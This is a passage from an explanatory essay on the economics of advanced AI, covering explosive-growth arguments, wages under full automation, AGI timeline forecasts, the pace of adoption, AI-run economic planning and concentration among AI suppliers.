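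Shulman also pointed out that fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks, which shows that complicated physical things can copy themselves quickly. His host, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly. Shulman agreed, but said this is partly because animals have to find food and people need years to learn, whereas a computer can copy a trained AI system in full. That is a good answer for software but a less convincing one for chip factories. By Shulman's figures, the chipmaker TSMC had about $100 billion of plant and equipment in 2022 and revenue of about $70 billion, so even with no other costs, it would need more than a year of sales to pay for a second set of factories.

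Binder and Shulman differ mostly in their assumptions about technology. Binder assumes production methods stay as they were in 2017, while Shulman assumes that vast numbers of AI researchers would improve them enormously.

Both also measure something different from Jones and Tonetti. Binder counts physical output and avoids converting it into GDP, which weights goods by their prices. If steel and robots become a hundred times as plentiful, they also become very cheap, so GDP could rise much less than the number of machines. Binder accepts that human services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods. An economy could therefore build factories very quickly while care of the elderly, if people still did it, hardly improved.

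### Energy, minerals, buildings and robots

Energy is plentiful compared with what people use now. Trammell and Korinek note that the world consumes energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Shulman thinks waste heat would be the hardest limit on Earth, because too much of it would make the planet uninhabitable. He puts the usable amount of energy at 5% to 10% of incoming sunlight. The lower figure is about 1,000 times current consumption, or ten doublings. If output grew at Binder's pace and energy use grew in step with it, the economy would reach that level in about a decade.

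Binder calculates that even large increases in mining costs would slow growth very little, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels altogether would take closer to two years than one to double.

Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, according to Trammell and Korinek. If that share stayed at 5%, full automation would still raise long-run growth more than tenfold. They also consider a harsher case, in which nothing can replace scarce resources and output eventually grows only as fast as people or machines find better ways to use them.

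Construction is slow partly because of rules. Shulman concedes that cities such as New York and San Francisco block much building, but he expects the work to move to places that welcome it, as Dubai has. Binder makes the same argument about countries, and Forethought, which interviewed him in July 2026, says his estimate still holds under heavy regulation. But a permissive country would still need chips, machine tools and materials, which other countries could refuse to sell.

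The supply of robots may limit growth the most at first. Epoch AI finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average and can't rise much above this trend until new factories open. Precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement, are especially scarce. They currently limit humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output.

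Binder expects production to reach tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI. At Epoch AI's average rate, humanoid production would take about 30 years to reach 17 million a year, so Binder's forecast requires much faster growth. The thirty-year trend may be a poor guide, because Epoch AI expects the limit on reducers to rise with demand, and an investment boom on the scale Binder describes has no recent precedent.

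A reader who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum objected more broadly that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Input-output tables can show how quickly industries could expand if their owners wanted that above all else, but not whether owners would want it or voters would allow it.

### Pay when machines can do the work

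As long as some essential tasks need people, automation tends to raise the value of human work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines can never do the last few tasks, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero. The machines' output becomes so plentiful that it is almost worthless, and nearly all income goes to the people who do the remaining tasks.

Full automation reverses this. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which compute can do every kind of work, though some kinds take a lot of it, and the supply of compute keeps growing. He shows that this economy would eventually automate all bottleneck work. People might keep some *supplementary* work, which the economy can grow without. His possible examples include hospitality, crafts, literature and academic economics.

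Once AI systems can do a person's job, pay depends on the compute it would take to replace that person. If an AI system can do an hour of a translator's work with $8 worth of compute, employers won't go on paying a translator $20. The translator's pay won't fall to zero either, because compute is scarce and each hour the translator works frees $8 worth of it for other uses. The same limit applies to supplementary work, because companies would automate it if the people doing it earned more than the compute to replace them costs.

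Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero because compute keeps growing and the number of people does not. Under Restrepo's formula, workers receive at most half of all income when the economy has as much compute as it would take to replicate all human work, and at most 1% when it has 99 times that amount.

Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and trade with one another as they do now. If they choose to work in the AI economy instead, their combined pay there must be at least as high. This result applies only to total wages, so a translator could still lose most of her income while others gained.

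The proof also assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. If the zone has to bid against AI companies for land and energy, its workers could end up worse off. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that wages and returns to land combined would still rise. Workers who own no land could still lose, though, because they would receive only the wages.

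Wages during the transition also depend on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, companies automate tasks gradually and total wages rise. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can change a labour market abruptly. Workers whose skills machines still lack may earn a large premium, but they lose it suddenly when their last tasks are automated.

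*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) disputes the assumption that compute can do everything. The paradox is that some things toddlers do easily, such as moving around a cluttered room, are harder for machines than chess. If even one essential physical task were impossible to automate at any price, people would still be needed, and the economy would remain in the partial-automation case.

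### When wages rise and when they fall

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills as the locals, wages end up roughly where they were once the country has built enough offices and tools for everyone. If the newcomers' skills are different, the locals as a group gain from trading with them. Scarce land makes both outcomes worse for workers. Their main results for full automation, when technical progress goes into improving machines, are as follows.

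| How well machines replace people | Do natural resources limit output? | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Closely but imperfectly | No | Rise rapidly |
| Perfectly | No | Stagnate |
| Closely but imperfectly | Yes | Could rise or fall |
| Perfectly | Yes | Fall towards zero |

The labour share falls to zero in all four rows. Trammell and Korinek also describe how wages could fall without any shortage of land. If robots become productive enough, owners invest in robots and stop buying the equipment that makes human workers productive. People then earn less because they have worse tools.

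Average pay can mislead in another way. Edhan and Hellman show that total labour income can shrink while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. If 100 people earn $50,000 each, and later only 20 of them still have jobs, each paying $80,000, the average wage rises by 60% while total pay falls from $5 million to $1.6 million.

### What would stay scarce

If machines make most things cheap, people will spend more of their money on whatever remains scarce. In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Imas and Trammell, Imas's main candidate was the *relational sector*, his term for goods and services, such as ballet, that people value partly for the human involvement. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that demand for them comes from a desire for exclusivity and status, because people want things that others also want and that not everyone can have. Even a perfect machine-made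 copy of a handmade bowl wouldn't increase the number of bowls made by that potter.

Shulman thinks people overestimate the demand for human services. He responds to the common claim that nobody would want a robot nanny by imagining one that is available day and night, knows the child well, never loses its temper and can give expert medical care. He also argues that if incomes are fairly equal, anyone who buys an hour of human service has to work about an hour to pay for it, and few parents would look after someone else's children all day so that another person could look after theirs. Restrepo similarly doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if the alternative was a team of tireless AI experts.

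These objections are strongest for services that people buy for their results, and weaker for religious services and for sport, where people care who is competing. Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend a good deal on horses and sailing boats, long after engines replaced them. But horses now do completely different work, and riding for pleasure requires far fewer of them than farming once did.

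### The evidence so far

The clearest data on jobs come from the payroll company ADP and cover millions of US workers up to June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

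The 19% is a decline relative to less exposed peers, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. If employment among those peers had grown by 10%, for example, employment among the more exposed group would have fallen by about 11%.

It also isn't certain that AI caused the gap. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). When borrowing becomes expensive, companies often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts people at the start of their careers most. But the gap has widened steadily since Brynjolfsson and his co-authors first reported it in August 2025, and other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the US and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Those falls began in 2022. Interest rates rose sharply that year, and ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of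 November, so timing alone can't separate the two possible causes.

If AI is the cause, the pattern looks like partial automation, in which AI systems take over routine work that companies used to give to beginners, while the judgement of experienced staff remains useful. The pattern is not evidence of what would happen if AI systems acquired that judgement too.

Programming already shows this kind of bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not keep up, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. By the same arithmetic as the journey example, releases would rise by about 30% if writing code made up a little over a third of the work behind them and nothing else got faster. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and find users for it.

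Shulman estimates that each doubling of the world's compute has historically brought only about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue, because computers could do so few of the economy's tasks. He expects that fraction to rise towards one or more as AI learns to do the rest. Tracking it could be a first step in judging whether the economy is moving from partial towards full automation.

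## How long could the transition take?

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do people's work run from 2027 to the end of this century. Much of that range comes from forecasters answering different questions. Someone can expect AI to match the best AI researchers next year without expecting it to run hospitals and building sites by then. Companies have to reorganise before they get much out of a new technology, and factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electricity. AI may spread faster, partly because it can do some of the reorganising itself.

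### What the forecasts are about

AI researchers call such forecasts "timelines", but the word covers forecasts of several different events. Zvi Mowshowitz lists some of them in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), from AI taking over AI research to a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Four events matter most for the economy: AI matches the best AI researchers, AI can do any job that people can do remotely, machines can do every job, and AI does most of the work in practice. AI might be able to do every remote job in a country while most offices there still run as they do now.

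The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines two events in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" beats the best experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives dates for similar events.

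The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers about two other milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* is AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* is the point at which people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

Since 2025, Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has given dates for several events. He gave some in interviews with Patel and others in a conversation with Matthew Barnett when they both worked at Epoch AI.

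| Event | Forecaster | Made in | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches or beats the best AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Probably in 2027 |
| | Patel | Nov 2026 | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| | Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| AI matches or beats the best experts in nearly every field | Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
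| | Daniel Kokotajlo | Nov 2026 | Over 50% before 2029 |
| | Ege Erdil | Nov 2026 | About 20% before 2029 |
| | Patel | Nov 2026 | By 2030 |
| AI can do any remote job | Ege Erdil | Early 2025 | About 2055 |
| | Ege Erdil | April 2025 | About 2045 |
| Machines can do every task | AI researchers (survey) | Dec 2024 | 2042 |
| | Ege Erdil | Nov 2026 | 2040 |
| Machines can do every occupation | AI researchers (survey) | Dec 2024 | 2098 |
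| Growth stays above 5% a year | Matthew Barnett | Early 2025 | 2035 to 2040 |
| | Ege Erdil | Early 2025 | About 2060 |

In estimating its dates, the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. No row gives a date for AI doing most of the work, because forecasters rarely ask about that directly. Sustained fast growth is the nearest substitute, though it is an imperfect one.

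Erdil's two dates for remote work differ by a decade, although he gave them within months of each other, so these medians are rough. Still, his forecasts have clearly shortened since 2023, when he thought AI that could do any remote job was about 40 years away. His latest date, 2040, is only five years earlier than his 2045 date for remote work, but that gap understates the change because the 2040 date is for full automation, which is harder because it includes physical work.

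In Patel's April 2025 interview, Erdil argued that people underestimate how much jobs involve because they see only the obvious task. A travel agent books flights, for example, but spends most of the day on other things. His co-founder Tamay Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI system could download an unfamiliar video game and play it to the end. In November 2026, Erdil told Patel that he expected AI to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, by 2027. He still put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 far below Kokotajlo's estimate, mainly because he doubted that better software could cause one without many more chips.

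### Why the earliest dates moved

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, then put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. By 10 November, the whole group thought 2027 likely. The biggest reason for the change was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

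Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, and the median run reached a superhuman researcher in February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. I trust the simpler extrapolations more, if only because a model that nearly ruled out what happened may have errors that also affect the few runs that matched.

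The same group's record is also mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But METR's estimate of the acceleration due to AI is about five months ahead of the scenario.

Patel changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Then AI models, which in 2024 could barely solve school competition problems, solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI is much better at well-defined problems than at inventing new theories. He argues that this matters less in AI research, where companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models better, and can measure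 it. But those measurements use scarce compute, whereas checking a finished proof takes little compute.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) thinks it is wrong to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

These revisions are not independent, because they rely on the same heavily redacted METR report and Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for help with his essay. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the forecasters most worried about extreme risks as a small world. Most of them expect such risks in a few years, not a few months. Naam's figures on how agents perform in real use at OpenAI and Google are also evidence against the earliest predicted dates.

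### What larger groups expect

Surveys cover more people, but their results go out of date quickly. AI Impacts collected its newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers surveyed gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents and is still cited in current debates, but it is now mainly of historical interest.

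The date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years after the date for automating every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the later event as also requiring economic deployment, but the definition requires only that people could build machines able to do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The gap probably comes from how people respond to different wording, and it is not an estimate of how long adoption would take.

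Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the survey replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. Their underrepresentation could make the survey's dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

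Forecasts are much earlier when AGI is defined more loosely. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Even so, just over half said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

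The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gave a figure of 23% for a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. The figure can be mistaken for the probability that the scenario would happen, and the institute changed its wording after a reader pointed out the problem.

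Economists expect modest effects on growth even if AI improves quickly. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. Respondents expected growth to rise by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year with moderate AI progress. They expected a substantial rise with rapid progress, but only the AI specialists thought growth would exceed 4% a year.

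Recent forecasts have tended to expect AI capabilities later than they arrived. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took between six and 18. This is a good reason to take seriously forecasts that AI capabilities will arrive early, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon insurers or hospitals will change how they work.

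### From a capable system to everyday use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". Although they call AI "normal", they expect a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In a July 2026 talk published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan described four stages: models improve, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with them, and organisations then change around them. He expects the last stage to take decades.

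One possible precedent for the transition is the switch from steam to electric power in factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and changed nothing else, which did not work well. The large gains came when they used electricity to put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers, as well as new labour laws.

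The economic historian Paul David measured how long American factories took to switch to electric power. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power in 1899. They reached about half around 1920.

An insurer that gives each claims handler an AI agent is roughly like the owner who replaced only the engine. To save most of the cost, it would have to redesign the forms, approval limits and computer systems built for human handlers, and decide what happens to the handlers. Regulators may want to know who is responsible for a wrongly refused claim. Customers may want to talk to a person, and trust can take a long time to develop, as it did with automatic lifts. Where the work is physical, someone also has to build the robots and supply the power.

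Narayanan says the comparison holds unless something like self-improving AI makes the future unlike the past. He takes that possibility seriously, but doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Patel's dates for superhuman research could therefore be right even if reorganisation takes decades, as Narayanan expects.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

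Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI argued in a 2025 conversation that adoption would be much faster this time. A company that lacks the software to connect an AI system to its work can ask the AI to write it. A developer can add a new ability to an app that people already have on their phones, then tell the users who would benefit. If established companies hesitate, competitors can offer a similar service for less, or investors can buy the companies and cut the staff. Sevilla and Edelman expected the more serious delays to come from data centres and other infrastructure.

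AI also started with advantages that electricity lacked. A factory owner in 1900 often needed a new building to use electric power, while offices today already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that most non-physical work had moved to computers before ChatGPT appeared, and that chip factories could switch to AI chips. The world's supply of AI compute has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

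People have taken up AI products quickly. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from over 800 million the previous October. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users went from about $1,000 of coding-agent use a day at the start of summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August, according to Patel. But AI companies can adopt AI unusually easily, and some weekly users may only ask for simple things such as recipes.

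Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. By February 2026, he said this had happened at Anthropic but not yet overall, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. The share was lower elsewhere, even though programmers there could buy much the same tools.

How much AI can shorten adoption depends on what causes the delay. Suppose an insurer needs a year to rewrite its software, a year to get a regulator's approval and a year to reorganise its staff, one after the other. If AI cuts the software work to a month, the whole change still takes 25 months, down from 36. A new insurer with no old software and few staff could move faster, though it would need a licence and customers.

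Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, simulates AI development and the economy together, calculating how automation, investment and growth would develop year by year. Its inputs include spending on compute, the pace of hardware and software progress, how much compute it takes to automate each share of tasks, and how easily cheap tasks can replace scarce ones. In the model, more automation raises output, which pays for more compute.

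The GATE model gives a different date for each set of assumptions, so it is better for comparing scenarios than for picking a year. The date depends most on how much training compute, adjusted for better software, full automation would take. If that adjusted compute triples every year, raising the requirement a thousandfold delays full automation by a little over six years, and nobody knows the requirement to within a factor of a thousand. The model also assumes that investors foresee the gains and spend accordingly, which tends to give earlier dates than if investors were cautious.

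### Which work would change first

Software and AI research are already changing fastest, partly because writing code doesn't require a licence. Sevilla and Edelman also expected AI to take over call-centre work and first drafts of contracts early on.

Other office work may change gradually in many occupations at once, rather than suddenly in one after another. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues asked experienced workers to judge AI results on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

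The standard was minimally sufficient quality, and at a 97% success rate about one task in 33 still fails to meet it. That failure rate may be acceptable for product descriptions but not for drug doses. Companies will therefore probably automate marketing copy well before legal, accounting or medical work that a qualified person has to sign.

Most physical work would probably be automated later, as Moravec's paradox suggests. Erdil and Barnett trace the paradox to evolution, which has spent a very long time refining skills that nearly everyone has, such as handling objects. The best chess players, by contrast, are vastly better than ordinary club players, which suggests that evolution never optimised people for chess. Barnett proposed assembling flat-pack furniture as a test for robots. Erdil expects robots to manage simpler jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed in 2027.

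Jobs won't be automated in a neat order, since driverless taxis already work in some cities while many office jobs have hardly changed. The tasks Jones and Tonetti give as examples of lasting human work, such as rewiring a renovated building, are likely to be among the last automated.

### Time to correct mistakes

The length of the transition affects how much people can learn during it. Suppose a harmful practice begins at the start of the transition, takes two years to show up in statistics, and the government needs another two years to respond. If adoption proceeds steadily over 20 years, the government responds when a fifth of the change has happened, but if adoption takes three years, it responds a year after the change is complete.

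A slower transition would give workers more time to adjust. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, half of today's workforce would retire during a 20-year transition. Only 7.5% would retire during a three-year transition, so nearly everyone whose job disappeared would need another job or source of income.

Slow adoption would not give people more time to deal with dangers that begin inside AI companies. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 while most hospitals still ran as they do today, and the time available to check it would depend on the company's schedule. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than this, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

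## Would one company, one government or many actors run it?

A handful of companies supply the most capable AI today, millions of firms and people decide what to use it for, and governments sometimes overrule them all. An economy run mostly by AI may not keep this mixture. It raises three separate questions: how the economy coordinates production, how many companies supply its AI, and who owns and commands the machines. For example, one company could supply AI agents to a million competing firms while pension funds owned its shares and a government kept the power to shut it down. Prices would probably survive in some form even under a single owner, and a few AI suppliers seem more likely than one. Ownership and political power could still become extremely concentrated.

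### Could AI plan an economy?

The best-known argument against central planning comes from Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Economists already knew the mathematical condition for an efficient plan, which is that any two goods must trade off at the same rate in all their uses. If a shipyard would give up three tonnes of coal for a tonne of steel and a railway would accept two, the shipyard can buy the railway's steel for two and a half tonnes of coal, and both gain.

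Hayek objected that no central planner ever has the necessary information. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular place and moment, such as the fact that a certain lorry drives home half empty on Thursdays. Statistics leave this knowledge out because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to people on the spot, who can learn what they need about everyone else from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and tin users economise without needing to know why.

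AI weakens part of this argument. An AI-run haulage firm would record every trip, and a central AI could read all the records. Copies of one system may also have less reason than human managers to hide spare capacity from headquarters. But some facts don't exist until somebody acts. No record shows whether people would pay $30 for the plant sensor until a company offers it at that price. A planner would also have more to keep up with, because millions of AI systems about as capable as itself would make more decisions than people do now, and make them faster. Hayek's argument is therefore strongest for new products and changing tastes, and weakest for routine logistics, which large companies already plan centrally.

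Even a single owner might want to keep markets. Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a state could own all the capital and still let AI entrepreneurs compete. Each entrepreneur would follow only prices and the facts that mattered to its own venture.

### A plan and a market with the same answer

The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming in 1939 to plan production. His work showed how closely a perfect plan resembles a perfect market. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) applies his work to an economy in which people consume but don't make or manage anything.

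The model consists of goods and processes. Each process uses up some goods and makes others, and the planner decides how fast to run it. The amount of each good left for consumers is

x = e + Σ z × (out − in)

where e is the natural supply of the good and z is the rate of each process. "Out" and "in" are the amounts of the good that the process makes and uses at a rate of one. No x can be negative, because production can't use more of a good than exists.

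Goods that reach consumers have market prices. For goods that are used up entirely in production, such as engines that only go into cars, the calculation gives each one a *shadow price*, which is the value of having one more unit.

A plan is *first-order optimal* if no small change to it would raise the value of what consumers get, measured at current prices. According to the theorem, a plan has this property exactly when shadow prices exist at which every active process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. If a process is profitable, its outputs are worth more than its inputs, so the planner should run it faster. A loss-making process should slow down or stop.

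Suppose an economy has 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. If homes get q MWh, they will pay 20 − 0.2q dollars per MWh. A data centre can turn 1 MWh into 10 units of compute, and a design firm can turn 5 units of compute into a design that sells for $4. Each MWh that goes to the data centre therefore produces two designs, worth $8 in total.

Households would pay almost $20 for their first MWh and less for each one after it. They should get power until they would pay only $8 for the next MWh, which happens at 60 MWh. The other 40 MWh make 400 units of compute, which make 80 designs. Consumers never buy compute directly, but its shadow price is $0.80 per unit, because one MWh costs $8 and makes 10 units. The data centre breaks even at that price, and so does the design firm, which uses $4 of compute for each $4 design.

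Suppose an ice maker could turn 1 MWh into $7 worth of ice. At these prices it would lose a dollar, so it should stay idle. If an inventor found a way to make the same design with 4 units of compute, the new process would earn 80 cents per design, a sign that the plan should change. The ice maker can decide from the price of power, and the inventor from the price of compute, without knowing anything about homes.

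The theorem therefore isn't an argument for either planning or markets. A central computer could calculate the $0.80, or competing agents could arrive at it by trading. The theorem also doesn't resolve Hayek's objection, because it assumes that somebody already knows every recipe and what every household would pay.

The planner's goal also needs careful wording. McAllester describes it as maximising consumption weighted by price, which is easy to confuse with maximising what consumers spend. In the electricity example, the two goals lead to different plans. (Value here means the most that consumers would have been willing to pay for what they get.)

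| Power sent to homes | Price homes pay per MWh | Total consumer spending | Total value to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 MWh | $14 | $980 | $1,070 |
| 60 MWh | $8 | $800 | $1,160 |
| 80 MWh | $4 | $480 | $1,120 |

Like a monopolist, a planner that maximised spending would send homes only 30 MWh, because scarcity raises the price they pay. McAllester's condition rules this out by judging each small change at current prices. When homes would pay $14 for power worth $8 in the data centre, sending them more counts as an improvement. McAllester warns that a system that adjusts a real economy step by step would have to stay aligned with this objective.

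The theorem also describes only a single moment, without inventions or growth. It covers only small changes, so a plan can pass the test while a completely different plan would be much better. It assumes that doubling a process's inputs doubles its output, which excludes the economies of scale that might lead to a single giant supplier. McAllester also sets fairness aside. He compares purchases to votes and notes that rich people have more votes. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if all consumers had the same basic income.

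Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, described a more decentralised arrangement in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, each with a limited task, such as designing a chip, testing a design or developing a new service. No single system would need goals that covered the whole economy. A customer could ask one service for a plan and pay competing services to find faults in it.

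Drexler's picture fits the way companies now divide work among specialised agents. It fits the underlying models less well, because a few general-purpose models do a very wide range of work. As a result, a customer who pays for a second opinion might get it from another copy of the same model.

### How many companies would supply the AI?

Training a leading model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs relatively little. If training costs $5 billion, a company with a billion customers has to recover $5 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $500. In May 2026, Second Thoughts counted only five companies that had been able to spend the billions needed for a cutting-edge model, and judged that three of them were spending without success. It named OpenAI and Anthropic as the two leaders. That judgement was soon out of date, because Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came second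 on the GDPx test in November.

Data centres add to the advantage of size, because students cannot train a leading model in a dormitory the way they could start Facebook. The Columbia University economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the US will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres from 2025 to 2032, according to Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption*. That is 3.63% of GDP a year, compared with 2.24% for the American railway boom of 1870 to 1890.

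Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together already earn nearly 90% of AI revenue, according to *What’s Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026), a Townhall opinion column that gives no source for the figure.

If better AI also speeds up AI research, a research lead could reduce a few suppliers to one. If software efficiency doubles every six months, a rival six months behind has software half as efficient as the leader's. If progress became ten times as fast and the rival stayed six months behind, the gap would be ten doublings, and the leader's software would be about a thousand times as efficient.

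One argument against a single winner is that once several companies have trained similar models, each can gain customers by charging little more than the cost of running them. Manidis and Roberts (2026) argue in *The Commanding Heights* that new frontier models become commodities within months. They expect lasting wealth to go to whoever controls the bottlenecks AI must pass through to become useful. They note that Gutenberg went insolvent and that the great railway fortunes were made by men who never built a locomotive. Trammell and Patel cite similar historical evidence that most of the profit from a new technology goes to owners of the things that complement it.

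Open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, also push prices down. The best ones are some months behind the leading closed models, but they may be good enough for a customer who needs routine invoices processed. The lead is worth more in cyber defence or AI research, where being slightly better than a rival can decide the outcome.

Not Boring's *Of Miracles and Moats* describes two possible futures for Anthropic. In one, its models improve themselves faster than anyone else's in a winner-take-all market. In the other, competition from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Chinese open models and newer companies slows its revenue growth until its commitments to pay for compute force it to sell itself to a company such as Amazon or Apple. The essay cites airlines as a warning that a wonderful technology can attract so many competitors that hardly anyone earns much from it. A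 sale to Amazon or Apple would be an odd result of fierce competition, since it would leave the market with one fewer independent supplier.

High training costs and low prices can exist together, and they suggest a market with a few suppliers and thin profits. That forecast is uncertain because the apparent winner keeps changing. In Faster, Please!'s *The business of AI* (July 2026), Azeem Azhar, who analyses the AI business, said that two years earlier he would have picked OpenAI as the winner and thought Anthropic was only playing around. He is sure both will matter in several years but does not rule out bigger winners. Azhar and the economics writer Noah Smith discussed the AI boom and a possible bust again in November but reached no firm conclusions, according to Smith's *Noah Smith and Azeem Azhar discuss the AI boom* (2026).

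Regulation could also reduce the number of suppliers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind supported him. Critics on the left and the right suspected self-interest. Doctorow's *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (2026) argues that the American giants would love to stop fighting one another and get protection from China. The American Conservative's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* applies the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation tends to protect established firms, because they can afford compliance costs that start-ups often can't. Its examples include Philip Morris, which lobbied for a US law that restricted the marketing a new cigarette brand would have needed.

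Stigler's argument is a good reason to look at who gains from a rule, but it can't show that the danger the rule is meant to prevent is imaginary. Townhall concedes that the companies' fears may be sincere. Legislators can also exempt small developers, although an exemption doesn't help a start-up that hopes to become a large developer.

### Who would own the machines?

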